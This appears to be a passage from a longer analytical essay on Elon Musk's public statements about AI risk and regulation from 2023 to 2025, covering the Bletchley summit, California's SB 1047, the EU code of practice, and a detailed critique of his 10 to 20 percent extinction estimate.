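Musk attended and spoke more openly than before about the limits of control. He said that people are neither stronger nor faster than other creatures, only more intelligent, and that for the first time they would face something far more intelligent than themselves. "It's not clear to me if we can control such a thing," he said, though he thought people could "aspire to guide it" in a direction that benefits humanity. *Elon Musk: AI poses major threat to humanity* (Duncan, 2023) reports these remarks and his view that AI is an existential risk, potentially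 the most pressing one, because it is advancing so fast.

Controlling a machine means being able to stop or correct it after it has started to act, while guiding it means shaping its aims beforehand and hoping that they last. The plan Musk had described for xAI in July was a form of guidance, to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would want to keep people around. If control is doubtful, outside oversight has to come while companies are still building and testing a system, because a regulator can give orders to a company but perhaps not to a superintelligence.

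At Bletchley he asked for a referee with a more modest role than the one he had described in Washington. He told William James of Reuters that he wanted "a framework for insight", so that an independent referee could observe the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm". He admitted that he did not know what the fair rules would be and said that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'* (Villegas, 2023) reports that he also worried that governments would "jump the gun" and make rules without enough knowledge. A referee who can only sound the alarm cannot enforce rules, but Musk's "at least" suggests that he meant this as a minimum to start from. City A.M.'s *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity* also reports his hope for an "international consensus", which helps to explain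 why he set the minimum so low, since governments are more likely to agree on watching companies than on punishing them.

### The conversation with Rishi Sunak

On the evening of 2 November Musk spoke in public with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London. Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* contains a transcript that, according to its editors, has only minor edits. However, it omits a joking exchange about the need for a fail-safe against rogue AI that Mediaite's *Elon Musk And Rishi Sunak Talk Robot Kill-Switches At AI Safety Summit* describes.

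Musk now said that governments should regulate "digital super intelligence" because it poses a risk to public safety. Most software does not, he said, and an app crashing on a phone is not a catastrophe. He dealt with regulators all over the world through his car, rocket and satellite businesses, and said he disagreed with probably less than one percent of their rules. He said that people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator feared that rules would crush innovation and be annoying. "And it will be annoying," he said, but experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing".

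Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk answered that AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, perhaps tenfold, and that governments were not used to such speed. He said a body that understood the technology and could warn the public would be "very powerful", even without firm regulations or enforcement powers. Sunak replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that." He had just told Musk that companies and governments at the summit had agreed that, ideally, governments should test models for safety before release, and he wanted Britain's new safety institute to be able to do this testing.

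Sunak's doubt was reasonable. A public warning can influence a company through its customers, its investors or the legislators who might act on it, but it does little to reduce the competitive pressure Musk had described to the governors. A warning could still be valuable if it persuades a legislature to act, which is roughly the role of insight in Musk's sequence of steps.

Musk also told Sunak why insight would be hard to get. He said he had a "slight bias" towards open-source AI because outsiders can at least see what is going on, but then questioned whether they really can. A trained model is "a gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", he said, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading it, although one can test it by running it. A referee with access only to a company's files would therefore learn little about how its models behave. It would have to run tests, much as Sunak was proposing,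 and would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

They agreed about China, whose participation Musk called "essential" because the whole effort would be pointless without it. He said the objection he heard most often was that China would ignore any safety controls and take the lead. His 2017 argument had relied on a US regulator, which left that objection unanswered. Musk now said that the Chinese leadership had taken AI safety seriously when he raised it on a visit earlier that year. China's signature on the declaration offers some support for his optimism, but signing a general warning is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

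He told Sunak that AI would on balance be "a force for good" but that the probability of its "going bad" was "not zero percent". This was vaguer than the outcome he had named in Washington, because AI could go bad without killing everyone. The next morning, Fortune reported, he announced that xAI was about to release its first AI to a select group. He said it was in some important respects the best in existence, so a referee for the leading AI companies would soon have had to oversee his company too.

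### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, Musk backed a specific bill to regulate AI, California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February, and the legislature was about to vote on it. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models, and the main federal measure was an executive order by President Biden that a successor could easily undo, according to *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024).

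The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as to some expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from an AI that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition did not specifically mention extinction, but it would cover a machine that escaped control and killed people.

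Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a detailed safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had already downloaded. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) adds that developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued them, and that the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations that updated the bill's definitions.

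This was much more than the observer Musk had asked for at Bletchley. The audits and incident reports would have supplied insight, and the Attorney General could have punished offenders. The bill also skipped the consensus that Musk had placed before any law, because much of the industry opposed it. The auditor was less independent than his referee, since the developer would choose and pay the firm, although the state would regulate the audits and the Attorney General could ask to see the full reports. (In July 2026 Musk gave the job of checking to competitors instead, when he proposed peer review between laboratories.)

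On 26 August, in the last week of the legislative session, Musk posted, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset", but said that, all things considered, California "should probably pass" the bill. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years and compared AI to any other product or technology that is a potential risk to the public. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quotes another post, in which he wrote that he was only being consistent and that the bill would affect xAI too, as most of its team worked in Palo Alto. Business Insider reports that he called his support a "bitter pill".

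Musk's best-known public warnings date from 2014, so "over 20 years" is hard to confirm, but his claim to consistency otherwise holds up well. He had been comparing AI with other regulated products since 2017. In the post, he also supported a law on the grounds of ordinary risk to the public, without relying on the extinction argument.

The endorsement put Musk at odds with OpenAI and Meta, which opposed the bill. Anthropic supported it only cautiously, and its chief executive still called some provisions "concerning or ambiguous". xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, so Musk could expect the rules to reach his own models. That makes his support more persuasive than a general call for a referee, because the bill might have burdened his own company. The burden would probably not have hurt xAI's position much, though, because its main American rivals would have shared it,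 as they would under the referee he had called for.

Opponents argued that the bill would slow innovation, and Meta's Yann LeCun said it would "essentially kill open source AI". Others feared that restrictions on American companies would help China. Some wanted Washington to act instead. Wiener agreed in principle but said Congress had "a very poor record" on regulating technology. Musk had thought a year earlier that Congress was not ready to legislate, and it had still not passed a law, which strengthened the case for a state law.

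The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

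The strength of this objection depends on the danger. Size is a poor guide to the risk from biased hiring software or a faulty medical tool, and Newsom was right to look at how people use a system. Size is a more reasonable test for the danger that worried Musk, because the most capable models have tended to take the most computing power to train. It becomes less reliable as developers learn to reach the same ability more cheaply. The bill allowed the state to change the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train could still have escaped the rules.

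### Washington and Brussels in 2025

Musk spent the first months of 2025 as an adviser to President Donald Trump, leading a campaign to cut federal spending and staff. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Musk's role in the administration is not evidence that he agreed with the revocation or advised it.

That summer his company had to take a position on European rules. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models but leaves some vague. For example, providers of the most powerful models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify how. To help companies comply, the EU published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July, before the duties took effect on 2 August. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright,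 and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign the code's safety and security chapter. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reports that the company wrote on X, "xAI supports AI safety," but called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. Meta said it would sign none of it. The Commission lists xAI separately, as a company that must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

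The choice matches what Musk had told Sunak, that governments should step in where public safety is at risk and can leave most other software alone. But it is modest evidence of support for regulation, because the Act's safety duties would have bound xAI whether or not it signed, and signing made it easier to prove compliance. Leaving out the transparency chapter is harder to reconcile with his earlier position, because that chapter gives companies a standard form for documenting their models, a simple kind of the insight he had wanted regulators to start with. In London he had associated the fear that rules would crush innovation with people who had never dealt with a regulator, but less than two years later xAI was making that complaint about part of the European rules.

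## The 10 to 20 percent estimate, March 2024 to March 2025

In September 2023 Musk told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but above zero. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 percent. Benzinga (2024) reports the remark in Spanish, along with his view that the probable good scenario outweighs the bad one. On 28 March, commenting on a video of the talk posted on X, he wrote that outcomes ranged "from terrible to great" but that "the latter is more likely imo".

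Few people would call a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction low. Musk did not say whether he had become more worried since September or had been using "low" loosely.

### One figure on five occasions

Musk repeated the estimate at least four times over the following year. In June 2024 Mark Read, the head of the advertising company WPP, interviewed him at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival in France. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Doubles Down on Free Speech* gives the fullest account of what he said there about AI. The Western Journal is partisan, but Business Insider also reported that he warned of "something terrible".

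In October he spoke by video link at the Future Investment Initiative, an investors' conference in Riyadh. The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* (2024) covered his remarks the same day. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) has slightly different wording for the key sentence but the same numbers.

Musk made the other two statements on podcasts in early 2025, while he was advising President Trump. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)*, a collection of quotations checked against a published transcript, quotes what he told the host, Joe Rogan. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, then interviewed him at the White House, and The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes Musk's answer.

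| Date | Occasion | What Musk said | Event described | Horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | Some chance that AI ends humanity, about 10 or 20 percent | The end of humanity | None | Benzinga |
| 19 June 2024 | Cannes Lions | Hinton thinks 10 to 20 percent, and Musk generally agrees with him | "Something terrible", then "annihilation or whatever" | None | The Western Journal |
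| 29 October 2024 | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh | "10 to 20 per cent, that it goes bad" | AI going bad | None | The National |
| 28 February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation" | Annihilation | None | Musk Wiki |
| 17 March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilating humanity | Five to ten years | The Spectator |

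Sources differ on the wording of the last answer. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, Musk replies only "Likely, maybe 10%", as if he thought annihilation likely, and the time frame is shortened to "Actually 10 years". The Spectator's version is more believable, because a moment later in the Singju Post transcript Musk says that the glass is "80 to 90% full", which only makes sense if he had just put the danger at 10 to 20 percent.

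### A steady number for different events

Musk's estimate hardly changed over the year, but the event he was estimating did. Killer robots annihilating humanity is only one way AI could end humanity, since it could also use an engineered disease. AI could also go bad without ending humanity, for instance by keeping everyone alive under permanent control.

The chance that AI goes bad must be at least as high as the chance that it ends humanity, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does so with robots. Someone can consistently give all three the same 10 to 20 percent only if they believe that nearly every bad outcome is extinction and that nearly every extinction involves robots.

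In May 2023, Musk said AI was more likely to put people under strict controls than to destroy them. In February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. If he still held his 2023 view, the chance of strict control would have been above 20 percent, and the two dangers together would have exceeded 40 percent. But he told Cruz that "extreme prosperity for all" was 80 percent likely, which, with a 20 percent chance of annihilation, leaves no probability for strict control.

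He may have changed his mind about the range of outcomes. He told Rogan that AI would turn out "either super awesome or super bad" and not "something in the middle". His figures would then add up if annihilation were the only super bad outcome. In the same conversation, however, he described an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" as "a miserable outcome", and people would survive that outcome.

A simpler explanation is that Musk has one stock answer to any question about AI catastrophe and uses the questioner's name for the catastrophe. "Killer robots" was Cruz's phrase. At Cannes he mentioned annihilation only when pressed to explain "something terrible", and he added "or whatever". If so, the change from "10 to 20" in Riyadh to "20" on Rogan's podcast isn't evidence of rising fear. He had picked the upper end of his usual range, and less than three weeks later he said "maybe 10" again.

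Retellings have made the figure look firmer than it was. Business Insider reported the Cannes estimate as a flat 20 percent, and Axios still gave Musk's p(doom) as around 20 percent in September 2026. That month, on the television programme *The View*, Cruz recalled his interview with Musk. In the version recounted in Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*, he had asked for the odds that AI destroys humanity, with no mention of robots. Robots did come up in the interview Musk gave in July 2026, where he again gave 10 to 20 percent, according to Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*.

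### Hinton's number

The only basis Musk gave for the figure was that Hinton held it too. He named Hinton at the Abundance Summit and at Cannes, and The National links the Riyadh estimate to Hinton as well. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", which weakens the case for deferring to him on this figure, even though he is a pioneer of the field. Musk's agreement adds a second estimate only if he reached a similar number on his own. His "probably agree" may mean that he did, but he has not shown how.

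A worked-out estimate would break the danger into steps. A forecaster could estimate the chance that anyone builds superintelligence within the period, the chance that, if so, its goals would conflict with human survival, and the chance that people would fail to stop it in that case. If those chances were 90, 40 and 50 percent, the product would be 18 percent, which is inside Musk's range. These inputs are invented, and other people would choose very different ones, but breaking the estimate up would at least show where they disagreed with him.

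Musk addressed only the first step. In Riyadh he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and what all humans can do together about three years after that. He told Rogan that AI would be smarter than all humans combined "around 2029 or 2030". These forecasts bear on when the danger might arrive, but they do not show how likely such a machine would be to kill people.

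Musk's habit of using round numbers is another reason not to read much into the exact range. In the interview with Cruz, he also divided the money he thought the government was losing into "80% waste, 20% fraud", and blamed the state of its accounts on "80% incompetence and 20% malice". He then gave humanity an 80 percent chance of prosperity and a 20 percent chance of annihilation. Since he used the same split for three unrelated things in one conversation, he was probably not measuring any of them. However, he did not make up the 10 to 20 percent range for Cruz, having taken it from Hinton a year earlier.

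### What the horizon adds

Of the five statements, only the one to Cruz comes with a time limit, which makes it possible to work out a yearly risk.

If the yearly risk r is constant, the total risk p over n years satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − p. A 10 percent risk over ten years is then about 1.05 percent a year, and a 20 percent risk is about 2.2 percent a year. These yearly figures are slightly more than a tenth of the totals because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before.

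Musk gave a range for the time as well as the probability. Over five years instead of ten, a 10 percent risk works out to about 2.1 percent a year and a 20 percent risk to about 4.4 percent. The highest annual risk consistent with his reply, 20 percent over five years, is therefore about four times the lowest, 10 percent over ten.

A constant yearly risk also doesn't fit well with his other beliefs. He expected AI to improve tenfold every year, which implies that the danger would be tiny in 2025 and come mostly towards the end of the period. "In five to ten years" may even mean that he expected no such danger before 2030. That was about when he thought AI would become smarter than all humans combined, so he may have expected the danger to arrive with superintelligence.

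Musk's optimism depends on the danger coming once, with the arrival of superintelligence, and then passing. That could happen if a friendly superintelligence stayed friendly and protected people from later ones, but Musk did not argue that it would. A world that kept building more powerful systems could run the risk again with each of them. If the risk were 10 percent per decade for fifty years, the total would reach about 41 percent, and at 20 percent per decade it would reach about 67 percent, leaving the chance of survival well below 80 percent in both cases.

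### Whether the good scenario outweighs the bad

Musk said at the Abundance Summit that the probable good scenario outweighs the bad one. He may only have meant that a good outcome is more likely, which is what he wrote on X a little later. His comparison to a glass that is 80 percent full, which he used at Cannes and again with Cruz, also concerned only likelihood.

Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on the size of the possible gain and loss as well as the likelihood of each. A player of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17 percent chance of dying, which is within Musk's range. The player is much more likely to survive than to die, but hardly anyone would take that risk for a small prize.

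The more interesting version of the claim weighs the possible gain against the possible loss. Let p be the probability of the bad outcome, G the gain if things go well, and L the loss if they go badly, both measured against a world that never builds superintelligence. The expected value of going ahead is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when G/L is greater than p/(1 − p).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is one ninth when p is 10 percent and one quarter when p is 20 percent. Going ahead is therefore the better choice if the gain is worth more than that fraction of what people stand to lose.

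That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If L is the whole value of the future that humanity would have had without superintelligence, then a successful superintelligence has to make that future more than 25 percent better to justify a 20 percent risk, and more than about 11 percent better to justify a 10 percent risk. Musk promises far more than that. He told Cruz that goods and services would become "close to free" and that tens of billions of robots would make or do anything people wanted. Anyone who accepts that prediction, and who is choosing only between building superintelligence and never building it, can agree with him without making an arithmetic mistake.

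The weak point is the size of G. Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, does not want to put an exact percentage on AI causing humanity's downfall, but is equally sceptical of a paradise in which nobody lacks anything. The Spectator's columnist doubts that people do well when something more capable displaces them, citing the indigenous populations of Australia and the United States. Musk has doubts too. At Cannes he spoke of a "crisis of meaning" and asked what the point of doing things would be if AI could do them all better. He told Cruz that the challenge would be finding fulfilment.

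Additional goods are also worth less to people who already have plenty. A comfortable thirty-year-old might reasonably refuse a bet with a one in five chance of death and a four in five chance of free goods and services, because death would end a life that is already good. Someone dying of a disease that a superintelligence could cure might accept the same bet at once. Counting future generations does not obviously settle the matter, because it increases both the loss from extinction, since they would never live, and the gain from abundance, which they would inherit.

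### The missing option of going slower

The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it. It leaves out at least one other option, building it later and more carefully.

Suppose that going slower lowers the risk from p to q but delays the benefits, which reduces their expected value by C. Each point of risk removed shifts a point of probability from the loss, L, to the gain, G, so going slower is better when (p − q)(G + L) is greater than C. If the gain and the loss are equally large and going slower lowers the risk from 20 to 15 percent, the reduction is worth a tenth of G. If the abundance would have lasted a century, with every year worth the same, each year of delay reduces the expected benefit by at most 1 percent of G. People could then wait about ten years before the loss from delay exceeded the benefit of the lower risk.

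The numbers are only illustrative, and longer-lasting abundance would justify a longer wait. A very large G is a poor argument for hurrying, because delay loses only part of the gain, while extinction loses all of it. Even if Musk is right that a good superintelligence is worth a 20 percent risk, accepting that risk could still be foolish if a few more years of work would reduce it to 15 percent.

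This argument holds only if the extra time reduces the danger, which depends on somebody using it for safety research that works. The delay must also apply to every leading developer, or the risk may not fall at all. C must include the people who die during the delay whom a superintelligence might have saved, and there could be many of them.

Musk accepted the case for slowing down in principle, but he had dismissed a pause as unrealistic when he launched xAI. His 2024 estimate therefore bears on whether going ahead with AI has a higher expected value than never building it, a question he had already set aside. That comparison is irrelevant if nobody can stop the technology.

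The conversation with Cruz shows how quickly people can stop considering slower AI development. After Musk had given his estimate and talked about prosperity, an interviewer said that America was in a race with China and that, if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. (Creepy Catalog attributes this preference to Musk, but in the transcript an interviewer expresses it.) Musk replied that America was likely to win and that the result would later depend on who controlled the factories making AI chips. Neither mentioned that robots that annihilate humanity would kill Americans too. Winning the race has value if the robots stay under control, or if American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones, but it has none in the scenario Cruz had just asked about.

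### Who accepts the risk

An expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. With eight billion people alive, a 10 percent risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 20 percent risk means 1.6 billion. Almost none of the eight billion have any say in whether a company trains a more powerful model.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares AI to an aircraft. If Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of planes had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not yet know how to make them safe, hardly anyone would tolerate it. AI is worse in one respect, since people cannot opt out of the risk as a passenger can by refusing to board. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose resignation post spread widely in September 2026, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling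 with our lives".

Musk has explained how he came to terms with the danger. At Cannes he asked whether, in the worst case, he would want to be around to see humanity's annihilation, and answered, "Probably, yes." He called this attitude "fatalism", and had said much the same in Paris a year earlier. It is a coherent way for one man to think about his own death, but it is no reason for anybody else to accept the risk, and most people have less to gain from the attempt than he does. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that when Musk spoke in Riyadh, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, up from $24 billion earlier that year. The technology's owners will receive a large share of the early benefits if it succeeds, but will lose no more than anyone else if it kills everyone.

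Defenders of going ahead answer that delay also harms people without their consent, since nobody has asked the sick whether they agree to wait. That is true, and it means that no policy can satisfy everyone. But extinction is permanent, while a society that has waited too long can still speed up, and this difference counts against haste. Elected governments could at least make the choice on behalf of their citizens, which is one argument for the regulator Musk had been asking for. In Riyadh, though, he complained about regulation, calling its growth in the United States a "slow strangulation" that would make large projects nearly impossible. It is unclear from The National's report whether he meant rules on AI, and two months earlier he had backed California's SB 1047.

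### Higher, lower and similar estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, thinks 10 to 20 percent is far too low. Axios gives his estimate as 99.99 percent. At that probability, the gain from the good scenario would have to be 9,999 times as large as the loss from extinction to balance the risk, and Musk's claim about the good scenario would not hold.

Axios does not report a time horizon for Yampolskiy's estimate, so it may differ from Musk's partly because it covers a longer period. A constant risk of 20 percent per decade would add up to more than 99.99 percent in a little over four centuries. Someone who thinks people would have to control superintelligence forever, with a new chance of failure every decade, could therefore accept Musk's figure for the next ten years and Yampolskiy's for the long run. If Yampolskiy means the next few decades, the two men disagree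 greatly, and he would have to show that nearly every way of building superintelligence ends in disaster, no matter who builds it or how carefully.

Other estimates are closer to Musk's. As of September 2026, Axios gives Hinton's estimate of human extinction as 10 to 20 percent, the same as Musk's, which Musk got from Hinton. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios has also given his range for a catastrophic outcome as 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's phrase is close to Musk's "goes bad" and could include disasters that leave survivors, so the 25 percent figure does not show that he considers extinction more likely than Musk does.

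The closest estimate to Musk's answer to Cruz comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Both men were estimating the risk of extinction, and the periods they gave overlap. But Hubinger gave no upper bound, and he made his estimate eighteen months later, when AI systems were far more capable.

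Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, is the best-known sceptic among them. He calls any such estimate a wild guess, but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He would clearly put the risk well below Musk's range, but the comparison doesn't show whether he would say one in a hundred or one in a million.

Informed people differ so widely that they are plainly not using a common method. The Spectator's columnist asks how Musk can assign odds at all, arguing that nobody can predict what a machine more intelligent than all of humanity combined will do.

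This objection is weaker than it seems, because someone can have a view about a result without foreseeing the details. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict with some confidence who will win. But the chess player can draw on thousands of earlier games between masters and amateurs, and nobody has seen an encounter between humanity and a superintelligence. That lack of precedent is a good reason to distrust the particular range of 10 to 20 percent, but not to put the risk at zero.

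The day after the Riyadh conference, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related complaint about other numbers Musk had given there. He objected especially to the claim that AI was getting ten times better each year, for which Musk had named no measure. "Quantitative vibes are still just vibes," Marcus wrote. He did not discuss the 10 to 20 percent estimate, which is less open to the charge of false precision because its upper end is twice its lower end and Musk usually hedged it with "could be" or "maybe". But Musk did not explain how he reached that estimate either.

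The estimate is also very hard to prove wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about twenty of them. Human extinction can happen only once, so an estimate of its probability can't be checked this way. If humanity is still here in March 2035, that will be consistent with Musk's estimate, which gave survival a probability of 80 to 90 percent, but also with an estimate that the risk of extinction was 1 percent.

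Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Musk's estimate makes most sense read this way, as saying that he takes the danger seriously but does not expect it to happen. Even a risk of 1 percent, a tenth of his lower figure, would justify a great deal of spending on safety. The claim that going ahead is worth the risk is less secure, because it depends on p(doom), the size of the gain and what a delay could achieve. Musk had offered guesses at only the first two.

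## Why he said he would rather be a participant than a spectator, June to December 2025

In June 2025 Musk repeated the 10 to 20 percent estimate, again crediting Hinton, and in the same interview explained why he was building AI anyway. He was speaking in San Francisco at a free conference for about 2,000 students and recent graduates, held by Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* lists Sam Altman and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the other speakers.

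### "Happening whether I do it or not"

Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, asked Musk whether he meant to build a robot army. Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, had just predicted that humanoid robots would far outnumber every other kind. He answered that he had been slowed down because he didn't "want to make Terminator real". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*, he said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that AI was "happening whether I do it or not". He said he would "rather be a participant" than watch, and that he and his companies were now going "pedal to the metal" on AI and humanoid robots.

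He had also mentioned "Terminator" in May, at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh. According to heise online's *Musk warns*, he said in a speech there that careless handling of AI could lead to a future like the film's, and he also promoted humanoid robots as a route to high incomes for everyone.

In his answer to Tan, Musk did not claim that his taking part would make AI safer. "I'd rather" expresses a preference that someone with no interest in safety could share. Later in the interview (published in full in Chinese translation by Roger's Note), he said that strict adherence to the truth matters most for AI safety and that xAI was aiming for it. He did not give this as his reason for taking part until October.

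### Grok 4 and "game on"

On 9 July 2025 Musk presented Grok 4, the new version of xAI's chatbot, in a late-night livestream. He called it "the smartest AI in the world" and said it was somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to our own. He asked whether this would be "bad or good for humanity" and said it would most likely be good. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, he said, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) gives the fullest account of these remarks, and Scientific American (2025) also quotes the closing words. Musk also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

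He had said much the same in Paris in 2023 and at Cannes in 2024, where he called the attitude fatalism. In July 2025 he said it again while releasing a frontier model of his own. As the head of an AI company, he had less reason for fatalism than a spectator, because he could test a model for longer, hold it back or change how his staff trained it. Hetzner thought Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his eagerness to overtake Altman, and pointed out that Grok had posted antisemitic abuse on X the day before the launch.

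Later that month, the entrepreneur Mario Nawfal posted a quotation from Jensen Huang, who had called Musk "superhuman" for how quickly xAI built Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis. Musk replied, "I resisted AI for too long. Living in denial. Now it is game on." Outlook Business' *xAI CEO Musk Says He “Resisted AI Too Long”* treats the post as a shift from caution to competition. A columnist for PC Gamer was less surprised and wrote that technological determinism, the idea that technology advances whatever people decide, had "a certain ring of truth to it".

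"Resisted" is an odd word for what Musk had been doing. He had invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI, tried to take control of it and, by July 2025, run xAI for two years. The word fits at most the years between when he left OpenAI's board in 2018 and when he founded X.AI in 2023, and Tesla was working on AI throughout that time. He also did not say what he had been denying. It may have been that AI was coming regardless, which he had already told Tan. If he meant that his earlier caution had been a mistake, the post is harder to reconcile with what he said in December.

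### "If I could, I would certainly slow down"

Musk told Joe Rogan on 31 October that he had long been saying "we need to slow down AI". He then gave a reason he had not given in June for being a participant rather than a spectator. He said a spectator "can't really influence the direction of AI" (in the wording of Rude Vulture's *I’ve been saying for years that we need to slow down AI*), whereas a participant can try to, and can try to build a truth-seeking AI "with good values that loves humanity".

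In December he told the podcast host Katie Miller, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't." He said both were advancing very fast whether he liked it or not, and complained that people mistake his predictions for his wishes. According to The Singju Post, which dates the episode to 10 December, he said AI no longer kept him awake but did give him nightmares, at one point many days in a row. "What am I supposed to do about it?" he asked. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* (2025) pointed out that he was racing to create the technology that gave him nightmares.

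Miller also asked Musk which technology he hoped nobody would ever invent. Musk named a virus that could kill all humans, and then inventions that destroy consciousness. He did not name superintelligence, although six months earlier he had put the chance that AI would bring annihilation at 10 to 20 percent. Perhaps he left it out because he expected it to turn out well, or because he saw no point in hoping that nobody would build it.

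Musk wanted to slow AI down, but he also had a reason to hurry. In September he had told the hosts of the *All-In* podcast that "if AI and robots don't solve our national debt, we're toast", according to The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025). The two views are compatible, since a delay of a few years could be safer for humanity but costly for the US Treasury. But Musk did not say how he would weigh safety against the debt, so it is unclear how much he would slow AI down if he had the power.

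### The argument and its first premise

Put together, his remarks from June to December amount to an argument in four steps:

1. Superintelligence and humanoid robots are coming whether or not Musk builds them.
2. Staying out would therefore change nothing.
3. Someone who takes part can influence how the technology turns out.
4. So it is better to take part.

Musk never set it out in this form, and he left the second step unspoken.

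"It's happening" can mean that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, or that it will arrive at the same time and in the same form whatever Musk does. The first claim is plausible, given the money involved and the number of companies trying. Musk told Tan that he expected at least five very powerful AI systems and perhaps ten, about four of them American. But staying out would be pointless only if the second claim were true. If xAI's absence delayed superintelligence by a year, researchers would have another year to make it safe, even if somebody was certain to build it in the end.

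Musk's distinction between predicting and wishing is fair, and it clears up some careless readings of what he says. It applies less well to his predictions about AI, an industry in which he is a leading investor. His prediction that AI will keep advancing is partly a prediction about what his own companies, xAI and Tesla, will do. The heads of rival companies can make the same prediction about one another, and all of them may turn out to be right only because each acted on it.

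People have sometimes paused risky research. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers held off until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. Stopping was much easier then because the scientific community was small and no companies had billions of dollars at stake. The example shows that "somebody will do it anyway" can be false for long enough to agree on safety rules, though it doesn't show that a pause on AI would work. Musk's premise is a reasonable forecast if nobody changes the rules, but it is much weaker as a claim about what governments and companies could do together.

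### What another competitor adds to the race

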